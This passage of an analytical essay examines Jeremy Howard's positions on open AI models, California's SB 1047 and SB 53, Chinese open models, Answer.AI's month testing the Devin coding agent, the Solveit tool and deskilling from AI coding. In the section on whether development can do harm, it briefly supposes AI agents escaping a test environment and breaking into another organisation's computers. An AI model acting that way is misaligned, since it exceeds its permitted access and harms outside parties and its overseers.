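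To make this dispute more concrete, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers measure marginal risk, the extra danger from an open model compared with closed models and existing tools such as search engines. Under their framework, an analyst identifies a specific threat, assesses the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states any assumptions. For cyberattacks and bioweapons, among other threats, they found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was.

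That finding helped Howard against anyone who claimed that the open models of the time were known to be dangerous, but it did not show that they were safe, and stronger models need new measurements. Comparing each new open model only with the previous one can also mislead, because every increase in risk may look small while the total becomes large.

### SB 1047 and Howard's objections

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, SB 1047, to prevent what later versions called "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill changed a lot over six months. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*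 (2024) describes the June version, and AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text.

| Version | Models covered | Main duty on developers | Models that other people fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Over 10²⁶ operations in training, or similar expected performance | Before training, certify under penalty of perjury that the model will have no hazardous capability, or adopt safeguards such as a "kill switch" | Developers must allow for dangers that appear only after someone else's fine-tuning |
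| June | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk of critical harm, and assess the model before using or releasing it | The original developer remains responsible until someone else spends 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning |
| Final | Same as June | Take "reasonable care" against such risk, with yearly outside audits from 2026 | Responsibility moves only if the fine-tuning also costs over $10 million |

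According to the Assembly committee, the most advanced models of June 2024 had used only about a tenth of the computing needed to fall under the bill.

Howard opposed the bill from the spring onward. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a personal submission to the bill's authors, Howard (2024) argued that developers could not prevent misuse of their models, just as the makers of web browsers and word processors could not prevent misuse of their products. If developers were liable anyway, he argued, only big businesses with legal teams could afford to build models. He also warned that the bill might cover many low-risk open models. This was a reasonable worry about the March version, which could have covered cheaper models as their performance caught up, but the $100 million minimum addressed most of it.

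In June, Howard (2024) made a more technical case in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, distinguishing between releasing a model (giving other people its weights and code) and deploying it (running it as part of a system). He wanted the law to cover only deployment, including deployment inside the company that built the model. A deployed system can have human oversight, an appeals process and automatic checks on its inputs and outputs, while anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

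His best example was Qwen 2, a Chinese model that described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China and called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a lie. With about 0.03% of the original training time, someone had fine-tuned it into Dolphin, which called Taiwan a sovereign state and described mass detention of Uyghurs. Wiener had proposed that the original developer stay responsible until someone else's fine-tuning used 25% of the original computing. Howard pointed out that this rule would have made Qwen's developer responsible for Dolphin's answers.

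The Assembly committee supported the bill but had the same doubt. It estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, while around 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour. It said it was "not clear" that developers could guarantee safety up to the bill's threshold. Its remedy was to let a state agency update the thresholds from 2027.

Howard's other technical objection, to the bill's definition of an AI model, was weaker. The bill defined a model as something that infers how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Howard argued that a base model only predicts missing words, so the bill would cover almost none of the largest models. But predicted words can influence people and computers, and he had long argued that learning to predict words gives a model general abilities. A court could easily have read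 the definition more broadly than he did.

Two days later, in a second article about the bill's definition, Howard (2024) reported that California officials had compiled it from earlier definitions that all described complete AI systems. In the previous article he had said that regulating only deployment would not reduce safety, but he now conceded that it "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm". He said legislators had to choose between tighter control by a few large companies and wider access for good and bad people alike. He called this a question of values, which is a more candid account of the disagreement than the previous article gave.

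### Amendments, veto and SB 53

Wiener replied to the open-source critics in May. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, he said he wanted the bill to be "light touch" and did not mean to cover startups. He promised to make clear that the shutdown duty applied only to models in a developer's possession, and that developers would not be liable after someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model. The June amendments limited the shutdown duty as he had promised.

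Supporters also denied that liability for software would be new. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, told 80,000 Hours that the common law had no exception for harm caused by a computer. Developers could already be sued, regardless of what Howard thought the rule for toolmakers should be.

Many people in open-source AI were still worried. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener on 8 August that they shared his goal of responsible AI but that the bill needed changes to avoid harming their community. A letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if held liable for other people's misuse of them. *Blenders Versus Bombs* compared the bill to making motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use of a motor, which might prevent some guided bombs but would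 also deprive society of blenders and dialysis machines.

A week later Wiener amended the bill again. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that "reasonable care" is the most common standard in existing liability law and means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that the new version also dropped the threat of perjury and a planned enforcement agency, the Frontier Model Division.

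These changes weakened step 2 of Howard's argument, because reasonable care requires much less than a guarantee that a model can never do harm. A developer could have published a large model after careful tests found no unreasonable risk. But the final bill still banned release where such a risk existed, and an open developer could not have relied much on safeguards that users can remove. The bill would have allowed many open models but could have kept the most dangerous ones closed, as its supporters wanted.

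The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. That objection was close to Howard's position. But Newsom also argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, which could justify regulating more models. He rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve, and said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

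The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that rules about use come too late, because once an unsafe system exists, governments cannot enforce limits on its users, let alone on the system itself. Howard had conceded the point about malicious users in June.

California did pass a law in 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Developers that use extremely large amounts of computing and earn over $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, adds that companies must report the most critical safety incidents and that the law protects whistleblowers. This is fairly close to the disclosure Howard had recommended,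 although it places duties on developers and not only on the people who use their models. Other states have since gone further, and in 2026 Illinois passed what Wiener's office described as the first US law requiring outside safety auditors.

### The gap between open and closed models

Howard feared that only a few companies would have access to the most powerful models. In July 2023 he thought the best open models were about as good as the cheaper commercial ones but worse than GPT-4 and Claude. By June 2024 he considered Meta's Llama 3 one of the most powerful models in the world, and two Chinese open models generally stronger.

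Howard predicted a closed frontier if governments effectively banned the release of weights. California did not do that, so the absence of a closed frontier by then doesn't refute him. Comparisons of published models also leave out any that companies use only internally, so people inside those companies may be further ahead than outsiders can tell, which is the advantage that worried Howard most.

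He also warned that month that restrictions in California would make Americans depend more on Chinese open models. But by his own account, China arguably already led in open models before any such law, so regulation can't have been the main reason for its lead.

A short gap between closed and open models would complicate the arguments of both sides in the safety debate. If open models catch up within months, keeping a dangerous model closed gives defenders only that long to prepare, unless other developers also hold back. But even a few months could help defenders repair software, and they would lose that time if the model were published immediately.

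### Can developing a model do harm?

In 2023 Howard wrote that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because models can't cause harm unless someone uses them. That claim would be harder to defend if a company were testing its AI agents' cybersecurity skills and the agents escaped the test environment and broke into another organisation's computers.

Howard's defenders could say that this would be use rather than development, because the weights would do nothing until the company ran them as agents that could act on other computers. Howard made a similar point in June 2024, when he wrote that a developer who connects a model to external systems during training or evaluation is deploying it and can cause harm. He wanted the law to cover such internal deployment.

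Supporters of regulating development could answer that testing is a normal part of building a model, and that in this case it would harm an outside organisation. Rules that apply only to finished products would not cover that testing. Howard's distinction still holds if "use" includes everything a company does with a running model, but then regulators have to look inside AI companies during development and testing. That is much closer to what Anderljung and colleagues wanted than the slogan "regulate usage, not development" suggests.

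SB 1047 would have only partly covered such an evaluation. Its final text required developers to have cybersecurity protections and a shutdown capability in place before training a model, but did not require them to assess the model for critical harm before using it solely for "reasonable evaluation".

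## Chinese open models, coding agents and human skill, 2025 and 2026

Howard warned in 2024 that a restrictive California law would push Americans towards Chinese open models. The governor vetoed the bill, and by 2025 Howard was praising those models. Over the same period, he also began to worry that programmers who hand their work to AI will forget how to do it.

Chinese open models and coding agents both came up in May 2025 on the MAD Podcast, hosted by the venture capitalist Matt Turck. According to the show notes for *Jeremy Howard on Building 5,000 AI Products with 14 People* (2025), the Chinese open models DeepSeek and Qwen were "quietly outpacing" closed ones, and companies really competed on efficiency and cost. One chapter covers why the coding agent Devin "isn't that great". Answer.AI had grown from about 12 people to 14 and planned to stay small.

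### Open models from China

Howard gave his own account that October in an onstage interview at the PyTorch Conference. In the transcript posted under his username, jph00 (2025), *Pytorch Con Fireside Chat with Jeremy Howard and Anna Tong*, he said that the best open models "are all Chinese" and that China is "saving us" from a future in which a few companies control AI. This didn't surprise him, because he had spent time in China and thought that its system invested heavily in computer science and mathematics and that many people there believed in openness. He hoped the United States would catch up, and praised Meta and Nvidia for publishing good models.

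Chinese companies may publish weights partly because they believe in openness, but they can also do it to win users from rivals that charge for access. If so, they may stop when it is no longer profitable, and the weights already published would soon fall behind newer models. The protection against centralisation that Howard sees in open models would then depend on the business plans of a few firms in China, whose government he would probably not trust with exclusive control of AI.

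Fine-tuning can remove a political bias that people have identified, as in Howard's example of Qwen 2, but it helps much less with a flaw that nobody has noticed.

Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, shared Howard's view that China led in open models, but he saw that lead as a competitive and geopolitical concern for the United States and its allies (Nolan, 2025, *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’*). He thought Western companies could recover with support from US policy and new open models from American labs.

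By July 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) was describing an "all-out panic" over cheap Chinese models that could increasingly compete with the most advanced products from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, urged Washington not to ban the Chinese models. Huang has a business interest in the matter, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. But a general ban would hurt law-abiding companies more than criminals, as Howard had predicted for other restrictions. A rule that kept Chinese models out of military systems, for example, would fit Howard's preference for regulating use.

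Anna Tong of Forbes, who interviewed Howard at the PyTorch Conference, asked how small labs could compete when training a leading model takes so much computing power. Howard compared AI to power stations and telephone lines. He thought governments should provide some of the infrastructure and guarantee some access, while private companies competed on top of it, so that the world did not end up with "10 different groups all spending a trillion dollars". In 2023 he had mostly discussed governments as a threat to open access. The two positions are compatible if the state supplies computing power without deciding who may use it to train and publish models, but Howard did not say how to ensure that.

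### A month with Devin

A coding agent is a language model that can use a computer, so it can run its own code, read the errors and try again. The startup Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as a fully autonomous software engineer. Users gave it tasks through the chat service Slack, and it worked on its own virtual computer with a web browser, a code editor and a command line.

Answer.AI's staff used Devin for a month and published every task they had tried in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025):

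| Type of task | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Devin did well at copying data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. Johno Whitaker also instructed it from his phone to build a tracker for the historical positions of Jupiter and Saturn, which it did. But it spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service did not allow, and invented features while doing so. Another staff member worked for several hours on Devin's attempt at a new feature, then gave up and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes. The team could not tell in advance which tasks would succeed.

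This was a useful diary but not a controlled experiment, because the staff chose the tasks, judged the results and did not systematically repeat the tasks with another tool. At least three of the failures involved nbdev, Answer.AI's unusual system for writing software in notebooks, so Devin might have done better on ordinary code. Cognition itself had reported that Devin solved only 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a standard test, which was well short of the reliability its publicity suggested. Answer.AI's 15% is close to that figure, though the tasks were different.

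An engineer at Liquid AI had a similar experience. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes how the engineer spent $212 on ten tasks, of which Devin completed one and partly completed another. Four months later the engineer was paying for Devin for personal projects and likened it to a few interns, but still found that it failed when tasks became slightly more complex. An agent that often fails can be worth having if people can quickly spot failing tasks and abandon them. Answer.AI's staff kept trying to rescue theirs, which they found more frustrating than the failures themselves.

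They decided to stay with tools that let the developer drive. By then they had also been building one.

### Dialogue engineering and Solveit

In August 2024 Howard gave Latent Space a preview of AI Magic, a tool for dialogue engineering. This work led to a product called Solveit, which about 1,000 people tried in a course at the end of 2024. Answer.AI opened it to the public in October 2025.

*Launching Solveit, the antidote to AI fatigue* (Whitaker, 2025) traced the method to the mathematician George Pólya's 1945 book *How to Solve It*. Pólya advised students to understand a problem, make a plan, carry it out while checking each step, and then look back at the solution. In programming, that means writing a line or two at a time and running it immediately.

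Whitaker's example comes from a puzzle in which each line of text holds a pair of numbers. The programmer wants the left-hand numbers in order:

1. Split the text into lines and look at them. There are six: 3 and 4, 4 and 3, 2 and 5, 1 and 3, 3 and 9, 3 and 3.
2. Take the first number from each line. The result is 3, 4, 2, 1, 3, 3.
3. Sort them. The result is 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4.
4. Put the working steps into one function, run it on the same text, and check that the answer has not changed.

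Whitaker used no AI here and acknowledged that an experienced programmer could do it all in one line. Someone who got stuck at step 2 could ask the AI about that step alone. The AI's input would include the notes, code and results already on the page, which would indicate what the person was trying to do.

The "dialogue" part is about keeping that page clean. Whitaker argued that a long chat full of errors and corrections makes further errors more likely, because mistakes often follow other mistakes in the text that language models learn from. In Solveit the user can delete a dead end, rewrite one of the AI's earlier answers, or hide messages from the model. Pinning an important message keeps it available when the conversation grows too long for the model to read in full. The explanation is plausible, but Whitaker gave no measurements, and later training can teach models to respond well to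 corrections.

Solveit's designers made it awkward to hand the AI a whole job. The AI's code does not run until the user adds it to the page, and in "Learning" mode automatic suggestions stay hidden unless the user asks for them. The reason given in *A Guide to Solveit Features* (Turgutlu, 2025) is that people who accept hundreds of lines of code they don't understand get stuck when they have to change it.

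Answer.AI's staff say they do most of their work in Solveit, including running servers and drafting contracts. Eric Ries used it to check facts and transitions in his new book, though Howard said it wrote none of the words. Students in the first course added a few hundred projects to a public showcase. People clearly like Solveit and can make things with it, but the students had signed up for a course on this way of working, and Answer.AI has not compared what they learned with what similar people learned using other tools.

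### Relying on commercial models

Much of this work depends on closed models. *How To Solve It With Code* illustrates the method with Claudette, Answer.AI's library for using Anthropic's Claude, and Howard has used OpenAI's most expensive subscription for difficult programming.

This is an awkward position for Howard, who had urged companies to fine-tune small open models. But a business that sorts the same type of message all day can train a small model for that task, while a programming assistant has to handle unpredictable requests. Solveit's method also does not depend on a particular company's model, so a good enough open model could replace the current ones. Until that happens, Anthropic and OpenAI can raise their prices or withdraw access, and Answer.AI has to accept their terms despite its warnings against centralisation.

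### Coding and software engineering

Howard made his fullest case about AI programming in an interview with Tim Scarfe, which Machine Learning Street Talk released on 3 March as *Vibe Coding is a Slot Machine* (2026). "Vibe coding" means describing what you want and accepting the AI's code without reading it closely. In the full transcript, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard says AI now types perhaps 90% of his code but has not made him much more productive, because typing was never the slow part.

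If a programmer spends 20% of the working day typing code and AI removes 90% of that time, the day's work takes 18% less time and output rises by only about 22%. Howard thought most of the remaining work was software engineering, meaning deciding what pieces a system needs, how each should behave and how they fit together. He cited Fred Brooks's old essay *No Silver Bullet* for a maximum gain of 30%, but Brooks claimed that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, which allows for gains far above 30%.

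The limit also disappears if AI can do the engineering. Howard said current models were very bad at it and "possibly" always would be, because good engineering often requires something new. He compared a model to a curve fitted through points on a graph, which follows the points closely but shoots off in odd directions beyond them. In his research he saw models go from very clever to "worse than stupid" several times a day, and he found it pointless to continue the conversation once that happened.

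His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Anthropic had used Claude to write one for the C language in Rust, and presented this as independent work. Howard had discussed it with Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system. In Claude's compiler, Lattner recognised design mistakes that only he had made. This is good evidence that Claude reproduced parts of LLVM, but it doesn't show how much of the rest of the compiler was copied. Scarfe pointed out that Claude could also run tests and correct its errors. Howard replied that Claude had already learned from existing compilers how to pass those tests.

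That reply applies less well to a story Howard told later in the interview. A new version of IPyKernel, the software that runs Python code in notebooks, kept crashing both of the programs he used it with. It had more than 5,000 lines of complicated code, all its tests passed, and he could not find the fault. OpenAI's Codex agent could not fix it either. After two weeks of alternating between Codex and OpenAI's $200-a-month model, he had what he believed was the only version that worked correctly with the new features.

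Howard could call this a recombination of familiar techniques. But if he counts every success as recombination and every failure as a step outside the training data, no result could prove him wrong. He conceded that nobody knows how far recombination can go, because the training data is so large. His curve analogy gives a reason to expect failures somewhere, but it can't show where they begin or whether the next model will fail in the same place. In the IPyKernel case, using a second, more expensive model was enough to get past the earlier limit.

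### The slot machine

The repair left Howard with what he called "a piece of code that no one understands". He didn't know whether it would break in a year, or whether he should rely on it for his company's product. He had found the process tiring and stressful, and had learned little about how IPyKernel worked.

He compared this way of working to playing a slot machine. The programmer adjusts the prompt, runs it and sometimes gets a feature, so it feels like a game of skill even when the result is largely chance. He credited Rachel Thomas with the comparison to gambling, including the "loss disguised as a win", in which a machine signals a win when the payout is smaller than the bet. In programming, that would be a feature that takes more work to maintain than it is worth. Scarfe recognised the feeling from 14-hour sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

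The comparison with gambling is limited because a casino fixes the odds against the player, while a programmer can test the code, learn which requests tend to work and switch to a better model. Howard is more convincing when he says people misjudge what they gain. He said almost everyone he knew who had become very enthusiastic about AI coding changed their mind once they checked how much of the software they had made with it they still used.

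His other evidence was weaker. He mentioned a study by his own company that had found a "tiny uptick" in what people shipped, but gave no figures. Scarfe guessed that he was about 50 times more productive when working alone. They also discussed a 2025 trial by the research group METR, in which developers were slower with AI but thought they were faster. The trial tested the tools of its time, so later agents may not slow people down. But the developers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of their own productivity, including Scarfe's and Howard's.

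Howard had been less negative about agents in May 2024, when he and Ries hoped for cheap ones that would keep learning from their work with each user. By the PyTorch interview in October 2025, he thought companies that relied on agents would "almost certainly" be slower after six months, and might find after two years that they had destroyed their ability to build lasting products. For the six-month prediction, he cited only people he knew, who he said were writing more code and shipping less.

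### Losing and keeping skill

When Scarfe asked about the risks of current AI, Howard said he worried most about people "enfeebling themselves". He based this on memory research, which finds that learning tends to last when it takes effort. He had studied Chinese for ten years with software that showed him each flashcard just before he would have forgotten it. It was exhausting, but he said he could still remember his Chinese more than 15 years later. Programmers who never struggle with a problem might miss the same benefit.

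He did not think automation always had this effect. At Enlitic, his medical company, software found possible nodules in lung scans so that radiologists could concentrate on judging whether they were malignant. Others had feared the doctors would lose their skills, but Howard thought the software made them more effective. It handled a separate task reliably and left the difficult judgement to the expert, whereas a coding agent may take over the judgement as well.

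Howard expected the effects to depend on experience. Beginners could now make simple applications they could not have made before, and veterans like him could check AI code at a glance. He worried about people with roughly two to 20 years' experience, because he had learned to read code by writing a lot of it. He wondered whether new developers should write everything themselves for five years, as young children do arithmetic without calculators, but said he didn't know.

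Scarfe described an Anthropic study that supports part of this. Most participants who programmed with AI learned little, but a few who asked conceptual questions kept learning. This suggests that how people use AI matters as well as whether they use it, which is the premise of Solveit. The study doesn't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have, or that people need a special tool to keep learning. Scarfe argued that skilled users could already work in small steps with Claude Code. Howard agreed, but thought a tool should make this the natural way to work, and that developers should evaluate tools by whether people come away with a deep understanding. Answer.AI has not yet published such an evaluation of Solveit.

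At the PyTorch Conference, Howard had also given a practical argument for keeping up one's skills and continuing to learn. If AI eventually does all the work, he said, everyone will be obsolete whatever they do now. If it doesn't, skilled people will be valuable and those who outsourced everything will not.

This leaves out a likely middle case, in which agents do most of the programming and people decide what to build and check the results. Practice at directing agents could then be more useful than practice at writing code. Howard dismissed knowledge of current prompting tools as ephemeral, comparing it to learning one company's cloud service without knowing how the internet works. He may be right about particular tools, but people could also learn lasting lessons from them about dividing up work and finding mistakes. Someone who checks an agent's work still needs to understand it, so his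 argument for deep knowledge still holds even if fewer people write code.

### The "even if" argument

Scarfe asked why Howard worried about who controls AI if he thought it was so limited. Howard answered that his case against centralisation was "an even if thing". If AI did become incredibly powerful, which he did not claim it would, he thought it would be a mistake to let one company or government have it to itself. He asked whether people would want only Elon Musk or only Donald Trump to have it.

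They were looking back at 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis and others signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Howard had written a reply with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Howard now thought their side had "probably won". He said events had shown the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on extinction risk from AI, to be wrong "at many levels", though he did not say which. He also compared such warnings to those of a doomsday cult, which nobody can refute unless the cult names a date.

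But a warning without a date has not failed either. Howard could say at most that the public conversation had moved on by early 2026, and it can easily move back. His "even if" argument doesn't require the warning to have failed, but it does require wide access to help defenders at least as much as attackers. Scarfe raised AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's concern that attack and defence may not be evenly matched, but moved on to privacy before Howard had answered.
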